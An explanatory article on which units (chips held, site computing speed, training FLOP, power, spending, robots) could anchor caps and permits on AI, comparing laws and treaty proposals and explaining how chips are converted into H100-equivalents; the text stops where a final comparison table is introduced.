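# Units for limiting AI: measuring chips, computation, capability, agents and robots for caps and permits

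## What a limit on AI needs from its unit of measurement

A limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that holds some quantity below a stated amount, such as the number of specialised chips in a country, the amount of arithmetic used to build one AI system, or the number of robots in a company's factories. Governments have set limits like this in other fields for decades. Fisheries ministries set quotas in tonnes of fish, and the European Union's carbon market uses tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI has no settled unit. The several candidates measure different things, so a company could comply with a limit written in one unit while doing what a limit written in another would forbid.

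AI 2040's *Plan A*, a detailed proposal from 2026, would need two units because it would cap both chips and robots. Thomas Larsen and five colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes forecasts about AI, offer the scenario as a recommendation and say they do not expect it to happen. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes American caps for 2032 of 80 million robots and 5 billion "H100-equivalents", a unit of chip capacity based on Nvidia's H100 chip.

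Inspectors would then have to enter buildings and count the chips or robots. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country would publicly declare its computing infrastructure, so chip inspectors would have a list to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a low-tech routine in which international inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips, and set up cameras to make sure that declared chips do not leave. Inspectors counting robots would first need to know which machines belong on the list. A humanoid in a warehouse presumably does, but a driverless truck or a welding arm bolted to the floor is harder to classify, and the LessWrong reviewer expects "important disputes" over the definition.

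### Chips, data centres and calculations

An AI chip is a processor that performs very many simple calculations at once, which is most of what a modern AI system needs from its hardware. The best-known type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. A data centre is a building that houses thousands of these chips, with the power, cooling and network links they need to work together. In Japan, for example, a consortium majority-owned by SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda is setting up a data centre with 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, 13,750 general-purpose processors and 140 megawatts of capacity, according to The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots*.

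The chips are used for both training and inference. In training, a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its output is good. In inference, the finished model answers users. A single answer takes far less computation than training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 law-journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, quotes figures for GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, of about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations for training and 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> for one inference, so a trillion inferences would equal the training. A popular model with hundreds of millions of users can reach that total and go well beyond it, and a limit on training alone would cover none of this inference.

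People in the field call all of this "compute", but Pistillo and colleagues point out that the word can mean either the hardware or the calculations it performs. Each meaning has its own unit. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and a total of FLOP measures work done. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a group of chips. Pistillo and colleagues compare FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to its speed.

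Take a chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which is close to the rated peak of Nvidia's H100 when it works with 16-bit numbers. A day has 86,400 seconds, so in one day at full speed the chip performs

10<sup>15</sup> × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP.

A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would occupy that chip for about 116,000 days, 1,160 such chips for 100 days, or 11,600 for ten. (Real jobs achieve only part of the peak speed, so the true figures are higher.) A ceiling on speed is therefore a different rule from a ceiling on work. A company that may own no more than 1,160 of these chips can still complete the run in a little over three months, and a run ten times larger in under three years. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats a training run that goes over a FLOP threshold or lacks a licence and a data centre that exceeds a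 maximum computing capacity as separate violations.

### Thresholds, licences, caps and permits

Much of the existing law uses FLOP to set trigger thresholds, which are levels above which duties begin but which nobody is barred from exceeding. Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and its provider must then test the model, secure it and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Pistillo and colleagues defend thresholds as a way to pick out models for closer examination.

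A licence is permission for a particular act, and an authority grants or refuses it case by case. Exports of AI chips already work partly this way. In November, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described a Commerce Department rule that restricts American sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. The official who handles an application has to know whether the chips are of a controlled kind, but doesn't need to know how many chips there are in the world.

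A cap is a maximum on a quantity, for one party or for all parties together, and a permit is a right to hold or use a stated amount of the capped quantity. Permits may be tradable. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, discuss Plan A as a scheme of this kind: companies would bid against each other for the right to build chips or robots, and the winners could resell it. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want a market too, but in calculations performed when companies deploy AI. Their model is the emissions market, where companies receive yearly allowances, trade them, and pay heavily for exceeding them. (Usage varies. A 2024 American bill that Pistillo and colleagues cite would have required a "permit" before the training of the largest models. In the terms used here that is a licence.)

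A threshold can use a crude unit because it sorts models one at a time, and a measurement error matters only for models near the line. The European and the former American thresholds differed by a factor of ten, and either could trigger paperwork. Errors matter more under a cap on a single training run, since a developer over the line has to stop instead of filing a report. They matter far more still under a cap on everyone's combined total, because the amounts must add up across holders and each holder's share depends on how the inspector has scored all the others.

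Suppose a country caps its chip capacity at 1 million units, and the drafters score a new chip at 2 units when it does the work of 3. A company with permits for 500,000 units buys 250,000 of the new chips and gets 750,000 units of real capacity. If its competitors do the same, the country ends up with 1.5 million units of real capacity under a cap of 1 million, even though every entry in the register is correct. Errors like this do not average out, because buyers choose whatever the rule undercounts. Overscoring a chip also does harm. Its owner has to buy extra permits to do the same work as everyone else, and if permits are traded, the extra demand raises their price for companies that own no such chip.

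### Five tests of a unit

Pistillo and colleagues list six properties that make training compute attractive to regulators. It correlates with capability, training cannot do without it, it is objective, a developer can estimate it beforehand, an outsider can verify it afterwards, and it costs so much that a threshold spares small firms. The list suits a trigger. The point about cost, for instance, is a reason to leave universities alone, and it does little for a cap that has to cover every significant holder. For a cap the requirements come out somewhat differently:

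1. An inspector can identify the thing. Shown the same object or event, two inspectors should agree on whether it falls under the rule. Chips in a data centre mostly pass, since they have model numbers and sit in racks. Training runs do worse. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for measuring training compute: most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, and leave out the trial runs before it and the fine-tuning after it. Two honest companies could do the same work and report different totals.

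2. Unlike items convert into one unit. A cap in plain chips would treat an H100 from 2022 and a Rubin from 2026 as equals. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, avoids this by converting each chip's processing performance into H100-equivalents, though everything then hangs on the conversion rule. For robots it is unclear what the rule would even be. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, from a research group that tracks AI trends, gives separate figures for humanoid and four-legged machines.

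3. Outsiders can check the count. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, names computing power as one of the most promising places to do so. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, give the practical reasons: the most advanced training takes tens of thousands of chips in power-hungry buildings, and very few companies can make those chips. The operator of a data centre also knows how many chips a customer used, of which type and when, with little view of what the customer was doing. None of this guarantees that rival governments would accept each other's numbers. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reported in September that the executive who had proposed pacing frontier AI conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be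 achievable.

4. The unit is hard to substitute around. If the rule covers data-centre chips, a determined buyer may turn to gaming hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of Plan A's chip rules, concedes the risk. If production of consumer hardware looked likely to reach about twice its current level, Plan A's response would be to bring consumer chips under cap-and-trade, to redesign them so that they cannot train AI, or both. FLOP limits have their own detours. A developer can build several models that each stay below the line and combine their outputs, or can spend less on training and more on inference.

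5. The unit follows what the limit is meant to control. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed, as Heim and colleagues note. If the fear is misuse of biology, a FLOP cap sized for chatbots misses systems of that kind. The fit also loosens with time, because better algorithms reach a given capability with less computation. And a single cap can have more than one purpose. The LessWrong reviewer sees two for the robot cap: to slow the shock to the labour market, and to stop a country from quickly rebuilding its chip factories if the deal collapses. A robot that stacks shelves matters a great deal for the first purpose and hardly at all for the other.

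A drafter who wants a unit to meet one of these requirements better will usually have to accept that it meets another less well. Chips are about the easiest thing in AI for a foreign inspector to verify, but counting them is an indirect way to measure the harm that most people worry about. A model's measured capability is more closely related to that harm, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that a test score can change with small differences in the wording of a prompt, or because the test questions had leaked into the training data.

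### Counting objects and measuring what they can do

The word "countable" covers both the identification test and the conversion test, which causes much confusion. Counting establishes how many separate objects there are, but even a perfect count doesn't show how much one object amounts to in terms of another, which requires a measure of equivalence.

The Japanese data centre shows the difference between counting chips and measuring their equivalence. An inspector with a floor plan could confirm the 27,500 GPUs within days, once someone had decided whether the 13,750 general-purpose processors also count. But the inspection could not establish how many H100s the site is equivalent to. Published figures often measure equivalence even when they sound like counts. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute, measured in H100-equivalents,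 tripled during 2025. The number of physical chips need not have tripled, since a newer chip adds more H100-equivalents than an older one.

The common claim that chips can be counted while AI agents and robots cannot combines several claims. Chips are well suited to counting, and there is a rule for converting between different chips, though people can dispute it. Robots are physical objects too, and with a legal definition and serial numbers an inspector could count them much as a registry counts cars, but there is no accepted measure of how much each robot should count toward a limit. AI agents, which are running AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools, are harder even to count. An agent is a process on a computer, and its operator can start a thousand copies and stop them before an inspector arrives.

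A missing conversion rule matters more under some caps than others. A plain count would work if all robots were much alike, but under the caps in Plan A it would soon stop working. Permits there cost on the order of $200,000 per robot, so nobody would use one for a robot dog. Buyers would use each permit for the most capable machine that the law still counts as one robot, and manufacturers would build such machines for them.

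## Choosing the quantity to limit

AI developers spend money on chips and electricity, use the chips to perform calculations, and get a trained model out of the calculations. A drafter could set a limit at any of these points. The candidates are the number of chips a company holds, the combined speed of the chips at one site, the total calculations in a training run, the share of a company's computation that goes to a given purpose, electric power, and money spent. None of them passes all five tests of a unit:

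| Quantity | Can inspectors identify it? | Do unlike items convert? | Can outsiders check it? | Main way around it | Fit with the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Yes, mostly | With a disputed rule | Yes, at large sites | Consumer chips, renting abroad | Limits every use, indirectly |
| Speed of a site | Yes, once "site" has a definition | With the same rule | Yes, at large sites | Linking small sites | Limits large, fast runs |
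| Calculations in a training run | Only with rules on what to add up | Fairly well | Poorly so far | Inference, reuse of older models | Follows one model's capability, loosely |
| Share of computation | Poorly | Yes, the units cancel | Poorly | Relabelling the work | Limits the mix, not the amount |
| Electric power | Yes | No | Yes, at large sites | More efficient chips | Weak |
| Money spent | Fairly well | No | Through audited accounts | Cheaper or subsidised chips | Weak |

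### Limits on hardware

A cap on chips held limits everything the holder does with them, but it limits any single training run only loosely, because a few chips can run for longer. The drafter also has to decide whether rented chips count against the owner or the renter. A cap on owners would bind the cloud companies, but a developer that rents all its capacity could still rent from a country outside the agreement. Limiting chip production avoids part of this problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that two of them cap chip production.

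Drafters usually limit a site's computing speed with large, fast training runs in mind. President Biden's revoked order contained a reporting rule of this type, which applied to clusters with more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s. The rule included networking because chips can train one model together only if they exchange data quickly.

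A speed limit also sets a minimum duration for a run of a given size. At 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP takes 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or 116 days, even if the chips always run at peak speed. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, it takes more than three years. A developer who lied about the total would still have to keep a site running for that long, which gives inspectors a long time to notice.

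Developers can get around a per-site limit by splitting work across sites. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes distributed training, where a developer trains one model across several clusters that each comply with the rules. Regulators could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the maximum size of those clusters, or getting internet providers to help spot suspicious data transfers. However, lowering the maximum size would make tracking more intrusive, and competent adversaries might evade the internet providers' detection. Inference is even easier to split up because users' requests are independent of each other, so a thousand small sites can serve them about as well as one enormous one.

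Raw speed also overstates what some hardware can do, because a fast chip gets little done while it waits for data from memory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide pause on large training runs. It considers adding memory speed and the connections between chips to the measure, but concludes that these vary too much to make a clear trigger and keeps them for secondary checks.

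### Limits on calculations

A limit on the calculations in a training run restricts how much computation can go into each new model. Calculations are easier to compare across different hardware than most units. Even Hooker, who wrote the best-known attack on such limits, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), accepts that the number of operations stays the same whatever hardware performs them. Which calculations to count is less settled, and a later section covers that question. Checking the total is a bigger problem. Ansari found that the European, American and British systems all rely on developers' own figures, and that none has an independent technical way to confirm them.

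Developers can also get around the limit in well-documented ways. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion paper on inference, lists four of them, taken from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand a model that someone has already trained, or use more computation for inference than would otherwise be efficient.

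A government that wanted more safety research could instead regulate how a company divides its computation, by setting a minimum share for safety research or a maximum share for building stronger models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models rules that hold such shares constant. Under a fixed maximum share, the restricted activity can still grow as the company's total computation grows. In the paper's baseline, installed computing capacity doubles every six months, so after 18 months a company that kept to its share would be putting eight times as much capacity into the restricted activity. It could also raise its allowance at any time by buying chips for something else. Inspectors would also have to judge what each job was for, and an experiment on how a model reasons can be recorded as either safety work or product development because it is often both.

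### Electricity and money

Large sites already have power meters. Ansari rates power as usable today for coarse detection, but notes that a power reading alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Power does not work at all for detecting small training runs, because they draw about as much as ordinary businesses. Training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that there are millions of mid-size commercial customers, which draw around 100 kilowatts each.

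A bigger flaw in using power as the unit of a cap is that newer chips do more work per watt. Koopmanschap and Barten allow 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, or 1 kilowatt each. At that rate, the 140 megawatts of the planned Japanese data centre would supply 140,000 H100s. The plan is to install 27,500 Rubins, at about 5 kilowatts each, and an inspector with only the meter reading could not tell which chips the site held. Companies would respond to the cap by buying the most efficient chips, which is good for the grid but loosens the limit.

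A spending cap also permits more computation over time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, the main defence of FLOP thresholds, put the hardware cost of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run at about $70 million, assuming a rather optimistic rent of $1.80 an hour for an H100. They also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a cap of $70 million would allow ten times as much computation after seven years. Prices also differ between buyers. A company that designs its own chips, or whose government subsidises them, gets more computation per dollar than one that rents.

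Money is more useful for sorting companies than for limiting them. New York's RAISE Act uses revenue to identify developers that can bear heavier duties. A new laboratory with billions from investors but no products on sale would fall below the revenue threshold, however large its models were.

### The figures in laws and draft treaties

The laws mostly count training calculations. *Beyond Training* lists the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as in force in September 2026. The United States no longer has a federal threshold, and states have set their own. California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act both apply from 10<sup>26</sup> operations. SB 53 has been in effect since January, and an Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

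New York opened registration on 10 November for a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), every developer of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates, must register and publish a safety framework. The thresholds in all three state laws trigger duties like these. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, describes the laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

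The treaty proposals go further. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four would forbid training above a stated total. These are Al Ramiah and colleagues' pause proposal; a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (2025) to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence; *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues; and the essay *Keep the Future Human*, which includes Aguirre (2025), *How to not build AGI*. The other four deal with verification and do not specify a total. They are *Verification methods for international AI agreements* and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, both mentioned earlier, and 2025 reports by Harack and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues.

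| Rule | Quantity and level | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in training | Presumption of systemic risk; testing, security and reporting duties | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training; clusters of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second | Reporting | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training; $500 million revenue for heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework | In effect since January 2026 |
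| New York RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training; $500 million revenue for heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports; registration and safety framework | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in training; 10<sup>23</sup> in post-training | Prohibition; monitoring of training from 10<sup>22</sup> | Proposal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in training | Prohibition | Proposal |
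| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in training; 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s | Prohibition; licences from 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> | Proposal |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in training; 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s | Prohibition; licences from 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> | Proposal |
| Four verification proposals | No figure | Depends on the agreement | Proposals |
| Plan A | Chips held, in H100-equivalents; robots | Holders need permits | Proposal |

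(One entry is softer than it looks. When Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss thresholds, they mention 10<sup>25</sup> as an example of an initial ceiling that would bring closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, classes it as a prohibition.)

The strict limits range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a factor of a thousand. If Heim and Koessler's cost figures are scaled in proportion, a training run at the lower limit costs about $700,000 in hardware time, which a start-up or a well-funded university group could pay. A run at the upper limit costs about $700 million, which only a handful of companies could pay. Pistillo and colleagues quote an estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is twenty times the lowest limit and a fiftieth of the highest. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grows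 about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would take about five years to grow from the lowest limit to the highest.

The level of the limit also determines how hard violations are to detect. At full speed, 116 H100s can complete 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 100 days. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a cluster of about 100 fits in a 12-metre container with no unusual cooling equipment on the outside. Completing 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in the same time would take 116,000 chips and over 100 megawatts, and satellites can reliably pick out data centres above about 10 megawatts. This is why the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring even very small clusters, whereas inspectors enforcing looser limits can concentrate on large ones.

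A tenfold difference in a trigger threshold used to determine whether any models were covered. In July 2024 a handful of models were above the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and none had officially reached the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would be above 10<sup>25</sup> and 81 above 10<sup>26</sup> by the end of 2028. On that forecast, raising the threshold from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> would exempt only about half of the 165 models.

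### The dispute over training thresholds

Neither side thinks that training computation measures risk directly. Heim and Koessler call it a very crude proxy, because computation correlates only loosely with how few errors a model makes in prediction, as do fewer errors with greater capability, and capability with risk. They argue for using it because a regulator must first decide which few models deserve an expensive examination, and this requires a figure that is cheap to calculate for every model and available before training starts. Capability tests can't be run until the model has been built.

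Other regulations also use crude proxies for harm. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder proxies should trigger lighter duties. The AI Act mostly follows this rule, since a provider whose model is above the threshold may try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

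Hooker objects that training computation is too poor a proxy even for sorting models. She writes that no government has justified choosing 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> operations over any other figure, and that small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Two models trained with the same amount of computation also get the same treatment even if only one has had safety training. The American order's special threshold for biology, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, shows how a threshold can fail to track risk. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without presenting a clearly different risk, and a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below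 half of the training set.

Her biology example is stronger evidence than the leaderboard. Parameter count doesn't measure training computation, since a small model trained on far more text may have used as much computation as a large one trained on less. Some of the small models' gains do come from better data and methods, as she argues, which lower the computation needed for a given capability. Heim and Koessler accept that, but see it as gradual progress rather than evasion. A developer who keeps the same methods and cuts computation to get under a threshold gets a worse model.

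Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a percentile, so that each year auditors examine the models in the top 5 to 10 percent on an index of several measures. A percentile gives an audit office a predictable workload. But it cannot serve as a limit, because some models are always in the top tenth, and if every developer doubled its computation, the same number of models would be above the threshold.

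Later work has mostly moved toward combining measures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training computation as its example of a proxy that can go wrong, because reinforcement learning (a later stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards) and computation at the time of use have both become more important. Cohere For AI's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, recommends complementary measures and clearer rules for calculating FLOP. Heim and Koessler had themselves suggested pairing computation with capability tests or the number of users, so the two camps differ little on how to sort models. The AI Act already lets the European Commission use such measures to designate models, and it presumes that a model has high market impact at 10,000 registered business users.

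### From a trigger to a cap

People who accept a threshold for reporting often reject it for anything stronger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds in computation and cost for duties such as registration, where the worst result is unintended paperwork for some companies. For rules on how companies may deploy a model, it calls for careful cost-benefit analysis. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, by a critic of such rules, concedes that a threshold was fine for getting OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the government, but predicts that thresholds will fail wherever a regulation imposes real costs.

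There are two good reasons for this. An examiner can clear a harmless model that a trigger has caught, but under a cap the crude proxy alone determines whether the model is allowed. Developers also gain much more by avoiding a cap. Avoiding a reporting line saves them some compliance costs, whereas avoiding a cap saves the whole product, which gives them reason to put a great deal of engineering into the four ways around training totals.

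A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could after three years produce what once required 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Heim and Koessler explain that regulators who use a compute threshold to trigger requirements already face a dilemma, because lowering the threshold keeps it at the same capability but also brings in more and more small developers. Lowering a cap would outlaw projects that were legal when their developers began planning them. Al Ramiah and colleagues still propose that an expert panel regularly revise the limit, guided by broad capability tests.

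The last difficulty is that a limit on each training run does not limit the total, since twenty companies could each complete five runs just below it. Tradable permits require a quantity that can be added up across holders, such as chip capacity or all the calculations a company performs in a year. For a cap on overall capacity, chips held are currently the better choice of the two, because inspectors can verify hardware without trusting the operator's logs. A limit on computation per training run works better as a second rule, for a government that specifically fears the next large model.

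### The gap over inference

None of the European, American or British training thresholds that *Beyond Training* examines counts inference. This mattered less when a model's abilities were largely fixed once training ended, but developers can now improve them afterwards by having the model reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that uses more inference. A training limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would prohibit only the first model.

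This substitution is limited. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that gains from extra inference tend to level off until researchers find ways past the plateau, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the inference might waste most of it. But regulators can't rely much on these plateaus, since research may remove them after a training limit is set. A training limit also doesn't restrict models that already exist. Their owners can run as many copies as they have chips for, and the number of copies matters a lot if the worry is lost jobs or automated hacking.

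Adding inference to the training total would make the threshold depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself, as the same paper explains. The same file could be legal on one customer's computers and illegal on another's. The paper tentatively suggests instead keeping 10<sup>26</sup> for pre-training and adding a lower threshold for systems that also use a lot of inference.

Aguirre would put the control in the chip, which would perform only a licensed amount of training or inference before it needed new permission. *Beyond Training* reviews 20 mechanisms for supervising inference and finds that 15 have a basis in existing commercial products. But it rates none of them as adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, and a treaty would have to deal with such states. A cap on chips avoids having to classify the work, because a chip counts the same whether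 it is training a model or answering questions. As a result, a hospital's diagnostic system needs permits on the same terms as an attempt at superintelligence.

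## Converting different chips into one unit

A register of chips lists hardware from several makers and many years, and a cap needs one total for the whole list. Regulators and analysts usually start from the peak speeds that makers publish. American export controls convert a chip's peak speed into a score called total processing performance, or TPP, while researchers more often express it in H100-equivalents. The result depends heavily on what the drafter chooses to measure. The H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China, counts as about 0.15 of an H100 by calculating speed and about 1.2 by how fast it reads its memory.

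### From a data sheet to a score

The basic step in AI arithmetic is the multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Chipmakers count this as two operations. A data sheet usually gives several peak speeds, because a chip runs faster at lower precision (fewer bits per number). An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers.

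The American definition of TPP, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), is

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length of the inputs),

added up over all the processing units on the chip. Since data sheets already count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, an inspector can simply multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the number of bits. For the H100 that gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800. If a chip scores differently at different precisions, the highest score counts.

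Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its numbers, so a maker can't double a chip's score just by adding a less precise mode. Halving the precision usually doubles the speed, which leaves the product unchanged. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits scores 4,800 either way. This correction works only while speed rises in proportion as bit length falls. If a maker makes only the chip's 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster, its TPP may rise by 50% even though 16-bit jobs run no faster.

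Some chips can skip zeros that occur in a fixed pattern, and makers often advertise the resulting "sparse" speed. For the H100, this is 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, compared with 989 without skipping. Most real jobs lack the pattern, so TPP uses the lower, "dense" figure. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that using sparse figures for some chips and dense ones for others can double a chip's rated speed relative to the others. A clerk copying numbers from brochures could easily make this mistake.

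The export rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. (Only circuits made with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area.) The measure dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau, which is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, wanted to stop buyers from getting around a limit on large chips by ordering more small ones. A maker that splits a controlled design in two gets two chips with half the TPP each, but the same density. The resulting test has two tiers:

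| TPP | Performance density | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Upper |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Upper |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Lower |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Lower |

Chips that nobody designs or markets for data centres fall outside both tiers if their TPP is below 4,800.

A cap that adds up TPP across all chips does not need performance density, because two half-size chips add up to the same total as one whole chip. Density is needed only when a rule assesses each chip separately. Regulators would instead have to set a minimum size for registering chips, and chips below it would not count toward the cap.

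To get H100-equivalents, an analyst divides a chip's score by the H100's score. With TPP, the divisor is about 15,800. But an analyst can also divide 16-bit speed by 16-bit speed, or 8-bit by 8-bit, and call the answer by the same name. Anyone who uses the unit, whether in a legal text or in an estimate such as the world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, should therefore state the rule, the precision and the H100 figure they divide by. (Nvidia sells more than one version of the H100. The one here is the SXM model, which goes into large servers.)

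### Why a chip rarely reaches its peak

A chip has to wait for data from memory, so its speed on a job can't exceed its memory bandwidth (the bytes it can read per second) multiplied by the number of operations the job performs on each byte. It also can't exceed the chip's peak speed. Engineers call this pair of limits the roofline model.

An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Its 16-bit peak is 989 trillion operations per second, so a job needs about 295 operations per byte to reach it. Operators can organise large training runs to exceed that ratio. Generating text for a single user falls far short, because for each word or piece of a word the chip reads every model parameter once, at two bytes each, and performs about two operations with it. At one operation per byte, the H100 performs 3.35 trillion operations per second, about a third of one percent of its peak. Operators get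 closer to the peak by serving many users together, so that the chip performs more operations each time it reads a parameter.

The H20 can read about 4 trillion bytes and perform at most 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it reaches its peak at 37 operations per byte. It is faster than the H100 on jobs that need up to about 44 operations per byte, but has only 15% of the H100's speed on jobs that need more than 295. There is therefore no single ratio between an H20 and an H100. The ratio depends on the job, and the owner can change jobs after an inspection.

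Memory size matters too. The H200 is an H100 with more memory (141 gigabytes instead of 80), as Epoch AI notes in the methodology for its sales estimates. A model with 60 billion parameters takes up 120 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on one H200 but needs two H100s. The two chips have the same TPP, and Epoch AI puts them in the same category, partly because Nvidia does not publish separate sales figures for them.

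Large jobs also depend on the links between chips. On a server with eight H100s, Li and colleagues measured data exchanges at 40% of the theoretical speed for one-megabyte messages and 93% for two-gigabyte messages. In their unit, eight H100s provisionally score 7.6 when fully linked and 4.0 when connected only by the public internet. The lower score is more appropriate for training than for inference, which is easy to split across chips.

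The last difference is software. A chip needs programs that split up the work and keep its circuits busy, and these improve for years after the chip goes on sale. Nvidia has had longer to write them than most of its rivals. A new Google or Huawei chip can therefore gain capacity from a software update, even though its data sheet and the number of chips an inspector would count stay the same. How much of a chip's peak performance a training run achieves also depends on the developer, but this is more of a problem for metering calculations than for scoring chips.

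### Five chips by three measures

The table converts five chips into H100s by 16-bit speed, by the fastest low-precision speed each offers, and by memory bandwidth. The H100 figures match those Li and colleagues use. The others are commonly quoted peaks for dense arithmetic, rounded, so a drafter should take the exact numbers from the makers' current data sheets. The Google chip is the TPU v6e (Trillium). Speeds are in trillions of operations per second and bandwidth in trillions of bytes per second, with H100-equivalents in brackets.

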